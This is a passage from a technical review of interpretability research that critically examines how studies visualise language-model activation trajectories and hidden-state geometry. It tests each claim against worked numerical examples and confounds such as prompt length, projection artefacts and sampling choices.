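The columns of $R(t)$ are the principal directions of the whole cloud of positions at layer $t$. The diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ contains the ratios $\sigma_i(t+\tau)/\sigma_i(t)$, which measure how much the cloud stretches along each direction. The rule therefore rotates and stretches each position along with the cloud. The last term, $w$, stands for everything this linear rule misses. The model itself involves no chance, but they describe each coordinate of $w$ as random:

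$$w_i(t,\tau) \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0,\; \alpha e^{\lambda(t+\tau)}\right)$$

For GPT-2 medium, $\alpha$ is about 0.64 and $\lambda$ about 0.18, so the variance grows by about 20% per layer. The measured errors average close to zero and follow a bell curve, except in the earliest layers. Sarfati and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to distinguish predicted positions from true ones. It was right 46–61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

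The classifier test is weaker than it looks, because the rule makes the two clouds match by design. It uses the shape of the cloud at each layer but ignores which passage is where. Suppose four passages lie along a single axis:

| Passage | Layer 12 | Layer 13, true | Layer 13, predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −2 | −6 | 4 |
| B | −1 | 6 | −2 | 8 |
| C | 1 | −6 | 2 | −8 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 6 | −4 |

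The cloud doubles in width, so the rule doubles every position. No classifier could tell the true positions from the predicted ones, since both sets contain −6, −2, 2 and 6. But the rule's squared errors add up to 160, while predicting zero for every passage would give 80.

Sarfati and colleagues found that the variance of the errors depends on the later layer, $t+\tau$, but not on the starting layer, $t$. Predicting layer 21 from layer 20 is then no more accurate than predicting it from layer 5, although a rule that followed individual passages should do better over one layer than over sixteen. The same pattern would appear if the rule contained no information about individual passages, because each error would then be the difference between two unrelated positions in the later cloud. The equation seems to describe how the cloud moves and grows, and it may contain little information about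 any single path. Comparing the errors with the spread of the cloud around its average would show how much it contains.

They also extend the rule to continuous time, with a linear drift and random kicks:

$$dx = \left[\dot R R^{\top} + R\,\dot S R^{\top}\right]x\,dt + \sqrt{\alpha\lambda e^{\lambda t}}\;dW$$

Here $S$ is a diagonal matrix of the values $\ln\sigma_i$, and $dW$ is the random kick. In simulations from layer 12 to layer 16, the resulting clouds resembled the true ones in two planes. However, ignoring the stretching, the total variance of the kicks over one layer is only about a sixth of the variance in the formula for $w$, so the two versions give different amounts of scatter for individual paths.

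The discrete rule gave similar statistics in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models. (The value of $\alpha$ printed for Llama 2 is −5.4, presumably its logarithm, since a variance can't be negative.) In Mistral and both Llama 3.2 models, the error at the last layer was much larger than the rule predicts. Sarfati and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning caused this but did not test it.

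### The long vector at position 0

Ning and colleagues used longer texts from books published before 1919. They ran 128 passages of 1,024 tokens through GPT-2 and 64 passages of 2,048 tokens through LLaMa-7B. They call the first model GPT-2 Large but number its layers from 0 to 11. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers and GPT-2 Small has 12, so the model was probably GPT-2 Small. Their blog post version of the paper has the same mismatch.

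In LLaMa, the vector at the first position (position 0) becomes unusually long after a few layers and loses the extra length near the last layer. Ning and colleagues fed in each token of the vocabulary on its own, and the great majority produced a very long vector, so the special token that normally begins every input is not the cause.

A single unusually long vector can dominate a PCA plot. Suppose the first vector in a 1,024-token passage is 50 times as long as each of the others. Its squared length is 2,500 times theirs, so it accounts for 2,500 / (2,500 + 1,023), or 71%, of the total squared length. The first component would point almost directly at it, and the other 1,023 tokens would appear as a small clump.

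PCA arranges the layers of both models in a clear progression once position 0 is removed and all vectors are scaled to unit length. Ning and colleagues averaged the vectors over passages or over positions before plotting them, so the plots show average paths. A random walk would also produce an orderly progression, and the plots can't show whether the layers follow any particular sequence of operations.

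The paper also averages over both passages and layers to show the effect of token position. In LLaMa, the early positions form a long tail that leads into a dense cloud of later ones. The paper suggests that this tail may come either from LLaMa's method of encoding position or from the output of attention varying less as it draws on more earlier tokens. The second effect would produce a tail even if the model did not encode position, because an average over a thousand tokens varies less than an average over four.

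### Attention and MLP outputs

The main finding of Ning and colleagues is that, in the middle layers of both models, the vectors that attention adds to the residual stream occupy a different region of the plot from those that the MLP adds. The separation appears with PCA, with and without scaling to unit length, and with UMAP.

The PCA plot is better evidence than most plots, because a linear projection can't create a gap that doesn't exist in the full space. But each point is an average over all passages, which removes most of the scatter, so the gap might be too small to distinguish individual outputs. The UMAP plots use individual outputs. Ning and colleagues fitted the map on 100,000 vectors and plotted 500,000 others.

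The plots do not explain the separation. The two parts might handle different information, or each might add a roughly constant vector to every token. Subtracting each part's average output before plotting would distinguish these explanations. Plotting an untrained network would show whether the architecture alone produces the separation.

Ning and colleagues traced some outliers in a UMAP plot of LLaMa back to the text. One passage of 90,068 vectors had a single outlier, the MLP's output for the full stop after the heading "Russian Pancakes". Another passage had 137, nearly all attention outputs for vertical bars. The full stop's vector was almost at right angles to that of one of the vertical bars, with a cosine similarity of about 0.08. UMAP nevertheless drew the full stop on top of the vertical bars, so a reader of the plot would have concluded that the model treated them alike.

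### Turning angles in three small models

Pandey and colleagues avoid such errors by computing all their results on the original vectors. They wrote 150 short prompts in five families and ran them through GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table gives the average angle, in radians, by which each path turns from one layer to the next.

| Family | Example | GPT-2 | TinyLlama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
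| Lexical variants | a small cat | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Words from a category | eagle | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Ambiguous words | He swung the bat hard | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Analogies | Paris is to France as Tokyo is to | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Multi-step reasoning | All mammals breathe air. Dolphins are mammals. Therefore dolphins | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

In GPT-2, the activation trajectories of reasoning prompts turn by about 45° per layer, and those of lexical variants by about 18°. Pandey and colleagues conclude that curvature increases with the complexity of the task. But the reasoning prompts are also the longest; one has about 18 tokens, whereas the lexical variants range from "cat" to "a large gray cat".

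Length can affect the angle because they average the vectors of all tokens in a multi-token prompt. Suppose each token's step consists of a part that all tokens share and a part of its own, and that the tokens' own parts are unrelated. Averaging over $n$ tokens shrinks the contribution of the second part. If successive steps have equal length, the turning angle $\kappa$ follows

$$\cos\kappa \approx \frac{a + b/n}{A + B/n}$$

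where $A$ and $B$ are the squared lengths of the shared and individual parts, and $a$ and $b$ are their dot products with the corresponding parts of the next step. With the invented values $A = 1$, $a = 0.7$, $B = 3$ and $b = 2.9$, one token gives an angle of 0.45, five tokens give 0.64 and fifteen give 0.73. The tokens behave in the same way in all three cases. Other values would make longer prompts turn less, but averaging can clearly produce differences of the size in the table.

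Length can't explain the whole table, since the trajectories of single words such as "eagle" turn more than those of the longer lexical variants. Complexity can't either, because naming an animal requires no more reasoning than adding an article to "cat", and "cat" appears as an example in both families. The families may also differ in how the vectors were extracted, since Pandey and colleagues use the word's own vector for single-word concepts instead of an average.

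Their four controls do not resolve this. Random category labels only test whether categories cluster. Changing the projection method can't affect angles computed without a projection. Shuffling the layers is too easy a test because almost any path looks different afterwards. Points in random order turn by about 120° on average. The untrained network is the most useful control, and the differences between families fell below 0.05 radians in it. But training also creates the shared shifts and the long vector at position 0, so prompt length could affect the angle in a trained model even if it doesn't in an untrained one. Scrambling the words of the reasoning prompts would be a better control because it keeps their length and vocabulary.

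**Convergence.** Pandey and colleagues also report that related words converge towards "attractor basins". At each layer $l$, their index subtracts the average distance within a category from the average distance to everything outside it:

$$CI(l) = D_{\text{between}}(l) - D_{\text{within}}(l)$$

The index rises from near zero to a peak of 0.41–0.58, compared with about 0.02 for random labels. This is reasonable evidence that the categories become more distinct. However, the index can rise even when related words move apart. For example, if the distance within a category grew from 0.3 to 0.5 while the distance to other words grew from 0.3 to 1.0, the index would rise from 0 to 0.5. Evidence of convergence would have to come from the within-category distance alone. Shuffling the layers removes the rise, but it would do the same to any rising curve.

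The similarity between successive layers is low at first, higher in the middle and slightly lower at the end. Pandey and colleagues interpret this as three phases of computation. The long vector at position 0 could contribute to this pattern, because it appears after the first few layers, keeps the average pointing in much the same direction, and then shrinks. But if it dominated the average, the similarity in the middle layers should be close to 1, and they report 0.70–0.85. A prompt containing only "cat" should also have an unusually long path in GPT-2, since its only vector is the one at position 0, but they report the longest paths for reasoning prompts.

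Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. For ambiguous words such as "bank", the distance between two contexts reportedly grows from 0.11 to 0.67 in GPT-2, a factor of 6.1, but the text gives 5.6. The caption of the matching figure refers to "mock data". In GPT-2, the means and standard deviations for reasoning prompts and lexical variants imply almost no overlap, which would give an effect size on ranks of about 3.4, but the table lists 2.31. Another group should repeat these measurements before anyone builds on them.

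### A separate t-SNE plot for each layer

Du, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, studied two models that reason at length before they answer, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking. They gave the models 200 school maths problems and asked for either detailed or concise reasoning. They then plotted the activations at each layer separately with t-SNE. The two kinds of prompt separate at around layer 8 of 28 in the first model and layer 11 of 36 in the second, and largely stay apart afterwards. In an appendix, Du, Gao and colleagues interpret larger separation as a sign of stronger divergence.

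The plots do not support this reading, because a gap on a t-SNE plot does not reflect distance in the full space and separate fits do not share a scale. The gap can also change when the effect of the request does not. Suppose the request always moves an activation by 2 units, at right angles to the differences between problems. If two problems with the same request are 10 units apart, two with different requests are $\sqrt{10^2 + 2^2} = 10.2$ units apart. The request then barely affects which points are neighbours, and the plot is mixed. If a later layer brings the problems 1 unit apart, the two distances become 1 and 2.2, and the plot splits into two clusters even though the request still moves each activation by 2 units.

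Du and colleagues describe the separation as nearly linear and take this to suggest that one direction controls how long the model thinks. But t-SNE is nonlinear, so a straight gap on the plot does not imply a flat boundary in the full space. Even a flat boundary would be weak evidence, because there are only 400 points in thousands of dimensions.

The plots affect the paper's conclusions because Du and colleagues start what they call the "latent-control layers" at the layer where the prompts separate. They set the end of this range with the logit lens, which applies the model's output decoder to an intermediate vector to find which words the vector makes most likely. For the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, the lens gives words such as "detailed" and "concise", most clearly in layers 13–15 of the first model and 16–22 of the second. The lens uses the whole vector, so this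 result doesn't depend on t-SNE.

Du and colleagues also used the lens just before a model wrote "Wait". Words such as "but" and "so" became prominent first, and "Wait" followed in later layers. They chose reflection words such as "Wait" from the ten most probable words at the final layer, so those words had to be prominent by the end. The earlier rise of "but" and "so" is more informative, although they chose these words at the layer where such words stood out most.

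They could measure growing divergence directly by computing the distance between the average activations for the two requests at each layer and dividing it by the spread within each group. They also test the importance of the thinking direction without a plot, by adding that direction to the activations.

### Which findings depend on a picture

| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| About 256 directions per layer preserve most of GPT-2's predictions | changes in the output |
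| The paths in GPT-2 lie on a ribbon | picture only |
| The cloud of positions rotates and stretches through the layers | full-dimensional statistics, mostly about the cloud as a whole |
| The vector at position 0 is unusually long | full-dimensional lengths |
| Attention and MLP outputs occupy separate regions | pictures, including a linear one that can't create a gap |
| Reasoning prompts follow more sharply turning paths | full-dimensional angles, confounded with prompt length |
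| Related words become more distinct from other words | full-dimensional distances |
| Detailed and concise prompts diverge more with depth | t-SNE plots only |

The length of the vector at position 0 is the most reliable of these findings because it requires neither a projection nor a comparison between different kinds of prompt. The turning angles are also free of distortion from projection, but they are weak evidence about reasoning.

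## Observations of language models from token to token

When the time index is the token position instead of the layer, a long text gives a path of thousands of points. Such a path would suit CEBRA, but searches of preprints and the web up to October 2026 found no published study that trains CEBRA on a language model's hidden states.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) cites CEBRA as an example of an analysis designed around the process that produced the data, but develops a different method for language models. The shapes that an earlier section predicted for CEBRA on a transformer, such as a separate cluster for each document, therefore remain untested. The closest published work trains a sparse autoencoder with a contrastive loss on neighbouring tokens.

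### Temporal sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers hope it corresponds to a recognisable concept. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160m, where an activation has 768 numbers, and on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where it has 2,304. The dictionaries have about 16,000 features, of which about 20 are active at a typical token. The result has more dimensions than the original activation, so it is not a low-dimensional embedding, and the method shares only its training objective with CEBRA.

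Ordinary SAEs treat every token as a separate example. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this is why so many SAE features respond to trivial patterns, such as the word "The" at the start of a sentence. A topic usually lasts for many tokens, whereas grammar changes from word to word. Bhalla and colleagues therefore reserve 20% of the features for "high-level" information and the other 80% for "low-level" information. The high-level features reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, and the low-level features reconstruct the rest.

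A contrastive loss applies only to the high-level features. If $z_t^{(i)}$ contains these features for a token in text $i$, and $s$ is the cosine similarity, the loss over a batch of $N$ pairs is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

plus a second term with the roles of the two tokens reversed. This is InfoNCE with an offset of one token. Unlike CEBRA's version, it includes the positive in the denominator.

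The loss has no adjustable temperature, so its temperature is effectively 1. SAE features can't be negative, so each similarity lies between 0 and 1, and a positive pair can count for at most $e$, or about 2.7, times as much as a negative pair. In a batch of 512 pairs, an encoder that gives every token the same features has a loss of 6.24, and a perfect encoder could only lower it to 5.24. The pressure towards consistency is therefore limited, and it competes with the need to reconstruct the activation.

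Bhalla and colleagues shuffle the pairs before training, so most negatives come from other texts. The encoder can then lower the loss by recognising which text a token comes from, the same shortcut that would produce document clusters in CEBRA.

### What the training rewards

To see what the features represented, Bhalla and colleagues ran multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark through Pythia and made t-SNE plots of the last 20 tokens of each. The high-level features clustered by question and by subject, and the low-level features by part of speech. Features from a Matryoshka SAE, which has a similar split but no temporal loss, clustered mainly by part of speech. Probes trained on the full set of features, without t-SNE, gave consistent results.

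In the high-level features, clustering by subject is more informative about the language model's activations than clustering by question. Tokens from the same question cluster because training treated neighbouring tokens as positive pairs. Different texts on the same subject were never positive pairs, and the loss pushed them apart when they appeared in the same batch.

The choice of pairs still affects what the features capture. When Bhalla and colleagues drew the positive example from up to about 25 tokens back instead of the previous token, probes for which question a token came from improved by 11 points. Probes for part of speech got 10 points worse, and probes for the question's subject barely changed. The longer offset thus mostly helped the features identify the individual text.

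They also joined unrelated texts end to end, including a biology question, a letter by Darwin and an article about *Animal Farm*. The most active features changed at the joins, although some kept firing into the next text. The encoder reads one activation at a time and has no memory, so this persistence must come from the activations. A CEBRA encoder with a ten-row window could blur the boundary by itself.

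### How smooth the features are

The paper's smoothness score is the largest change in a feature between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation, averaged over the features that fire in a text. A lower score means a smoother text. In Pythia, the score is 0.09 for the high-level features and 0.17 for the low-level ones. Over all features it is 0.12, the same as for the Matryoshka SAE. The temporal loss seems to have separated smoother features from rougher ones without making the dictionary smoother overall.

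The loss rewards similarity between the high-level features of neighbouring tokens, so the smoothness of these features isn't independent evidence that the model's computation is smooth. It does show that the activations contain enough slowly changing information for the SAE to learn smooth features and still reconstruct the activations nearly as well as other SAEs do.

A later replication makes even the smoothness less certain. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, retrained Temporal SAEs on the same layers with the same 20–80 split. In the table, "slow" means the high-level group, except in the last row (explained below).

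| SAE | Pythia, slow | Pythia, fast | Gemma, slow | Gemma, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka (Bhalla and colleagues) | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Temporal (Bhalla and colleagues) | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Temporal (Luo and colleagues) | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Persistent (Luo and colleagues) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The Gemma results match exactly, but the order in Pythia is reversed. With set-ups this similar, the cause is unclear.

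The score is also a poor measure of how long a feature lasts, because it records only the largest jump. A feature that turns on and off at half strength throughout a text would score better than one that turns on once at full strength and stays on for 200 tokens. Luo and colleagues therefore measured persistence directly, by tracking how much of the extra activation along a feature's direction remained some tokens after the feature fired. This measure did not clearly separate the Temporal SAE's high-level and low-level groups. Although they were comparing the Temporal SAE with their own method, the result suggests that the labels "high-level" and "low-level" describe how the groups were meant to behave better than how they actually behave.

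In their method, each feature has a memory:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)}$$

Here $a_j^{(t)}$ is the feature's response to the current token and $h_j^{(t)}$ is the running average used to reconstruct the activation. Each feature has its own learned $\lambda_j$. At $\lambda_j = 0.95$, a new token contributes only 5% to the average, and half of an old response remains after about 13 tokens. The low scores in the last row, for the 1% of features with the highest $\lambda_j$, are therefore largely the effect of averaging. However, training produced high values only where carrying information forward improved the reconstruction.

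The strongest evidence for slow structure in this work comes from ordinary SAEs, which have no temporal loss and no memory. Luo and colleagues compared continuous documents with a control made by joining sentences from different documents. Features persisted longer in the continuous documents, and earlier feature values helped to reconstruct later activations there but not in the control. Some information in the activations therefore lasts beyond a single sentence, and the SAEs' training did not impose this persistence.

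### Predictable and novel components

Lubana and colleagues examine the assumptions about time built into an ordinary SAE. Its loss is a sum over tokens, with no term that connects one token to another. In Bayesian terms, this is equivalent to assuming that the features at each token are independent of those at other tokens, and that each position needs about the same number of features.

In tests of two language models, the activations violated both assumptions. Their intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many directions they can vary in locally, rose steadily with position in the text, but it stayed almost flat for an artificial signal whose statistics did not change over time. Projection onto the space spanned by the activations at 500 earlier tokens in the same text accounted for up to 80% of an activation's variance.

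The 80% figure measures how much of the current activation a combination of earlier ones can express. This is more than the earlier ones could predict in advance, because the projection uses the current activation to find the best combination. Some of the 80% would also arise by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, 500 unrelated vectors would on average capture 500/4,096, or 12%, of a random vector's squared length. The observed figure is far higher, so the correlation with context is real, but much of it could come from components that all activations share.

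Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts. An attention module turns the earlier activations into a context direction, and the "predictable" component is the projection of the current activation onto it. In simplified form, with $c_t$ as a context direction of length 1,

$$x_t = \underbrace{(c_t \cdot x_t)\,c_t}_{\text{predictable}} + \underbrace{x_t - (c_t \cdot x_t)\,c_t}_{\text{novel}}$$

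The predictable and novel parts are at right angles, and only the novel part has to be sparse. If $x_t$ is (3, 4) and the context points along the first axis, the predictable part is (3, 0) and the novel part is (0, 4).

Lubana and colleagues report that the predictable part divides stories into events and follows smooth trajectories through conversations between a user and an assistant. The method contributes to this smoothness, as is also true of the high-level features of a Temporal SAE. A Temporal SAE is trained to give neighbouring tokens similar features, whereas Temporal Feature Analysis computes the predictable part from the context, and the contexts of tokens 500 and 501 differ by only one token. The event boundaries are more informative than the smoothness, because a slowly changing average would tend to blur them.

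According to Luo and colleagues, the method's attention module also adds about a billion parameters, compared with about 16,000 for their $\lambda_j$ values, and the method reconstructs activations less accurately at the same budget.

*Priors in Time* also explains how an SAE can make a smooth path through activation space look like a series of abrupt changes. If the activations vary locally in more directions than the number of features the SAE may use at once, it has to switch to a different set of features even between close neighbours. Researchers need to check the original activations before attributing either steadiness or abrupt changes in SAE features to the language model.

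### The emotional course of a story

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, have followed activations through short stories. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a collection of synthetic stories, with 2,500 for fitting and 500 for testing. They collected two sets of data at the end of each sentence. For the first, they asked the model to rate the story so far from 0 to 10 for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. Each rating is the average over the model's probabilities for the eleven numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

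$$y = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=0}^{10} i\; p(i)$$

For the second, they gave the model only the story and recorded the activation at the last token of the sentence. They then mapped the six ratings and the 4,096-dimensional activations separately, mostly with UMAP. In their main example, the hero falls into a hole, finds frightened creatures trapped further down and rescues them. The path on both maps starts in a positive region, moves to a negative one and returns.

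Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds*, a blog post about the study, describes such paths as running along a manifold of emotions. The way Bigelow and colleagues fitted the maps makes paths likely to look like this. They fitted UMAP only to the 1,000 sentences rated highest for each emotion, so the regions for each emotion reflect the selection as well as the model. They then added the stories to the finished map. UMAP places a new point close to its nearest neighbours among the fitted points, so a path on the map is unlikely to leave the manifold, even if the activations do.

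The path is smooth because each rating covers the whole story so far. The ratings after the 19th and 20th sentences, for example, have 19 sentences in common.

A linear probe at layer 9 links activations to ratings better than the map does. It bypasses the map and predicts each rating from all 4,096 numbers. On held-out stories, its typical error was 0.09 for emotions, 0.09 for a set of genres, and 0.11 for six arbitrary concepts chosen for their lack of obvious structure. The activations therefore contain information about the ratings even when nobody has mentioned emotions to the model.

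Whether an error of 0.09 is good depends on how much the ratings vary. The probe explains 91% of the variance if their standard deviation is 0.3, but only 19% if it is 0.1. Comparing the probe with a simple count of emotional words would also help in judging the result, since a sentence about a frightened creature could reveal its tone without any model of the story. The good result for arbitrary concepts shows that a rating can be easy to decode without belonging to a meaningful geometric space.

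To compare the UMAP maps of ratings and activations, Bigelow and colleagues found the centre of each concept on both maps and correlated the distances between centres. The correlation was 0.92 for emotions, 0.89 for genres and 0.71 for the arbitrary concepts. Six concepts give only 15 distinct distances, so a correlation of 0.71 would have a $p$-value of about 0.003. The paper reports less than 0.001, which suggests that the calculation counted each distance twice or included the zero distance from each concept to itself. Long distances on a UMAP plot are also unreliable. Correlating distances computed from the original ratings and activations would avoid that problem.

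The emotion centres also match human judgements of how positive and how energetic each emotion is, with a correlation of 0.93. Goodfire attributes this to the human writing in the training data, which seems right. The circle of months came from word statistics in much the same way, so static word embeddings would be a natural null model here too. Bigelow and colleagues also changed the activations and measured the effect on the ratings, a kind of evidence covered in the next section.

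### A landscape made of answer probabilities

Studies of reasoning take their points from the text that a model writes while it works on a problem. The plots in *Landscape of Thoughts* look like maps of activations, but Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape of Thoughts*, did not use hidden states to make them. After each sentence of reasoning, they measured how surprising the model would find each answer option. For an option $c$ with $|c|$ tokens, after reasoning $s$, this is its perplexity:

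$$d(s,c) = p(c\,|\,s)^{-1/|c|}$$

A question with five options gives five numbers, one per option, which are divided by their sum. t-SNE then reduces them to two numbers, which are plotted as a point. A path on this plot shows only how the model's answer probabilities change, so two models with completely different activations could produce the same path.

Before running t-SNE, Zhou and colleagues add a landmark for each option, with a 0 for the option itself and 0.2 for each of the other four. A path that approaches a landmark is supposed to show the model converging on that answer. Working through the formula for answers of one token shows that it doesn't always do so:

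| Probabilities of A, B, C, D, E | The five numbers | Distance to landmark A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 each | 0.20 each | 0.20 |
| 0.80, then 0.05 each | 0.015, then 0.246 each | 0.09 |
| 0.80, 0.17, then 0.01 each | 0.004, 0.019, then 0.326 each | 0.28 |

In the last row, the model gives A a probability of 80% but lies further from A's landmark than a model that gives every option the same probability. Perplexity grows quickly for unlikely options, so the three options with probabilities near zero dominate the calculation.

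Zhou and colleagues ran several models on 50 maths problems and report that larger models converge faster on the correct answer, and that incorrect reasoning settles on its answer earlier than correct reasoning, sometimes within the first 20–40% of the text. They say their claims rest on the original distances rather than the t-SNE plot, which is the right standard. But they sorted the paths by whether the final answer was correct, so most correct paths were bound to end near the correct answer, and where a path ends is therefore less informative than when it settles.

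### Steps that double back

Anderson tracked final-layer hidden states through more than 25,000 solutions written by an 8B and a 70B Llama model, and summarised each path with metrics computed in the full-dimensional space. One of these, the average cosine between successive steps, is about −0.4 for both models in all four subjects. Anderson interprets this as an oscillation and suggests that attention and the MLP drive reasoning in opposite directions.

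Points with no connection between them would give nearly the same number. Suppose successive activations $h_1, h_2, h_3$ vary independently around a common average with variance $\sigma^2$. The middle point is the end of one step and the start of the next, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h_2-h_1)\cdot(h_3-h_2)\big] = -\sigma^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_2-h_1\rVert^2 = 2\sigma^2$$

and the cosine is about −0.5. If the similarity between two activations instead falls by a factor $\rho$ for each token between them, the cosine is about $-(1-\rho)/2$. A value of −0.4 needs only $\rho = 0.2$, a slight resemblance between neighbours. A topic shared by the whole text would make no difference, because it cancels out of every step. The final layer has to predict a different word at each position, so weakly related neighbours are what one would expect there, and the result needs no opposing forces.

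Anderson's other main claim is that scale reorganises legal reasoning but leaves mathematical reasoning unchanged. The evidence is the number of principal components needed for 95% of the variance:

| Subject | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 501 | 274 |
| Science | 237 | 235 |
| Maths | 501 | 501 |

Three of the six values are exactly 501, which suggests that something in the calculation, such as a cap on the number of components, limited the count. If so, the true values for maths could differ between the models without the difference appearing in the table. The two models also come from different releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so they differ in more than size.

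The direction from the first activation to the last also became more similar across legal solutions, with an average cosine to the mean direction of 0.94 in the larger model, up from 0.72. Anderson calls this "crystallization". More uniform openings and closings could have the same effect, since the calculation uses only the first and last activations. Comparing solutions with identical first and last tokens would distinguish between these explanations.

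Models that reason without writing words avoid the jumps that different words cause, but their paths are short. In the study of COCONUT and CODI by Duraipandian and colleagues, the later internal steps cluster together in t-SNE plots, but position on the plot only weakly indicates whether the answer is correct. Clustering in a t-SNE plot can't show that a model has settled. The weak link to correctness is also a reason not to treat the cluster as the region where the model has solved the problem.

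### A surface drawn through 400 texts

*Dynamic Manifold Evolution Theory* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) draws the boldest inference from a token-level plot. It assumes that a model's states always lie on a low-dimensional manifold and move smoothly towards attractors. To test this theory, Zhang and Dong had a DeepSeek-R1 model continue the phrase "The future of AI is" 400 times, for 100 tokens each. The fan-shaped surface discussed in the opening section comes from these texts and also appears in the revised version, *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*.

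Paths that start together and then diverge should look like a fan when projected, whatever their dimension. Suppose 400 paths leave the same point and each takes 99 steps of length 1 in random directions. The 39,600 steps would span several thousand dimensions, but a linear projection would still show the paths spreading out from one point. Colouring the points by time and drawing a surface between the paths would make the projection look even more orderly. The first version of the paper says its plot rules out a random walk, but it doesn't include one for comparison.

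The 400 texts are also less varied than one would expect from their number. They come from 40 combinations of sampling settings, with ten texts each. At the lowest temperature, where the model almost always picks the most likely next word, many of the ten are probably near copies. Even if the states did lie close to a surface, that surface might be specific to the one opening phrase the texts share.

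A direct test would count the dimensions needed to describe new texts from other prompts. The revised version's procedure keeps enough principal components to reach 85% of the variance, and that number is better evidence about the claim than the surface is. Estimates from other studies vary widely with the definition of dimension. Anderson estimates an intrinsic dimension of about 20 to 25 for written reasoning, but needs hundreds of linear components to reach 95% of the variance. Lubana and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension keeps rising with token position. None of these figures is close to two or three, though "low-dimensional" may be a fair description compared with thousands of dimensions.

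Zhang and Dong ran controls, but for a different claim, that three properties of the paths predict the quality of the text. They call one property "state continuity", but its formula gives the average step length, so a high value means the states jump further. The controls replaced the states with random vectors, shuffled their order, or shuffled which quality score went with which path. According to the revised version, all three brought the effect of continuity on perplexity close to zero. But its table shows that shuffling the order only reduced the coefficient from −0.96 to −0.55, and it remained highly significant.

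They also describe three phases in individual paths: exploration, then expansion, then convergence on an attractor between tokens 70 and 100. They interpret the last phase as the text reaching a natural close, but the experiment stopped every text at 100 tokens, whether or not the model had finished.

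## Interventions: whether the plotted geometry affects behaviour

A network can hold information that it never uses. Suppose a layer records the topic of a passage in two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, which are equal for every passage, and the later layers compute an output $y = 3h_1$. Then $h_2$ predicts the output as well as $h_1$ does, and their plots are identical. Changing each number separately while the model runs shows which one affects the output. Adding 1 to $h_1$ raises $y$ by 3, while adding 1 to $h_2$ has no effect.

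To test whether the plotted geometry affects behaviour, researchers replace an activation $h$ with another vector $h^*$ and run the remaining layers. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, cite papers arguing that probes and visualisations can't support claims about a model's behaviour without such tests. The conclusions a test supports depend on every difference between $h$ and $h^*$, and the two often differ in more than the plotted feature.

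### Moving a path to another point on the plot

In their study of Llama, Fernando and Guitchounts found that the two-dimensional paths of 1,000 passages followed a common route. They then asked whether the model would return to this route after a disturbance. They laid a grid of typically 10 by 10 points over the PCA plot, converted each point back into an activation and put it in place of the original one at the input to attention. For a grid point with coordinates $z_1$ and $z_2$, the new activation is

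$$h^* = z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2 + \mu$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two principal directions and $\mu$ is the average activation over all passages and layers.

If $d_l$ is the difference between the moved path and the original one at reading $l$, and $f_l$ is what the next attention or MLP part adds, then

$$d_{l+1} = d_l + f_l(h_l + d_l) - f_l(h_l)$$

If a part of the model adds the same vector to every input, $d$ doesn't change and the two paths run in parallel. The paths approach each other only if the model's response opposes the displacement. Arrows that converge on the usual route are therefore more informative than a smooth path or a group of similar paths.

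After moves in the early layers, most arrows pointed back towards the usual route over the next 12 readings, or six layers, but the paths had not rejoined it by the last layer. After moves halfway up the model or later, the arrows did not point back but were still orderly, which a shift common to all inputs could explain. The paper is inconsistent about where recovery is strongest, naming layers 7, 15 and 23 in its results section and the lower layers in its discussion. Moves at layer 31 left the paths far from the usual route, but they had only one reading left in which to recover.

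The larger problem is that the formula for $h^*$ replaces the other 4,094 dimensions with the same average values at every grid point, which deletes most of what the activation held about the prompt. Even a grid point that lies exactly on the original path differs from the original activation. The much smaller GPT-2 model in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* still needed about 256 directions.

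The model may therefore have been responding to the missing information rather than to the new position. If the earlier tokens keep their activations, attention can copy information about the prompt back from them, which could move the path towards its usual region even without an attractor. The plot could also show a recovery while the overall difference grows. For example, a path that starts 10 units from the unperturbed path within the plotted plane might end 2 units from it in that plane but 30 units away at right angles to the plane.

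A cleaner test would keep the activation and change only its plotted coordinates:

$$h^* = h + \delta_1 v_1 + \delta_2 v_2$$

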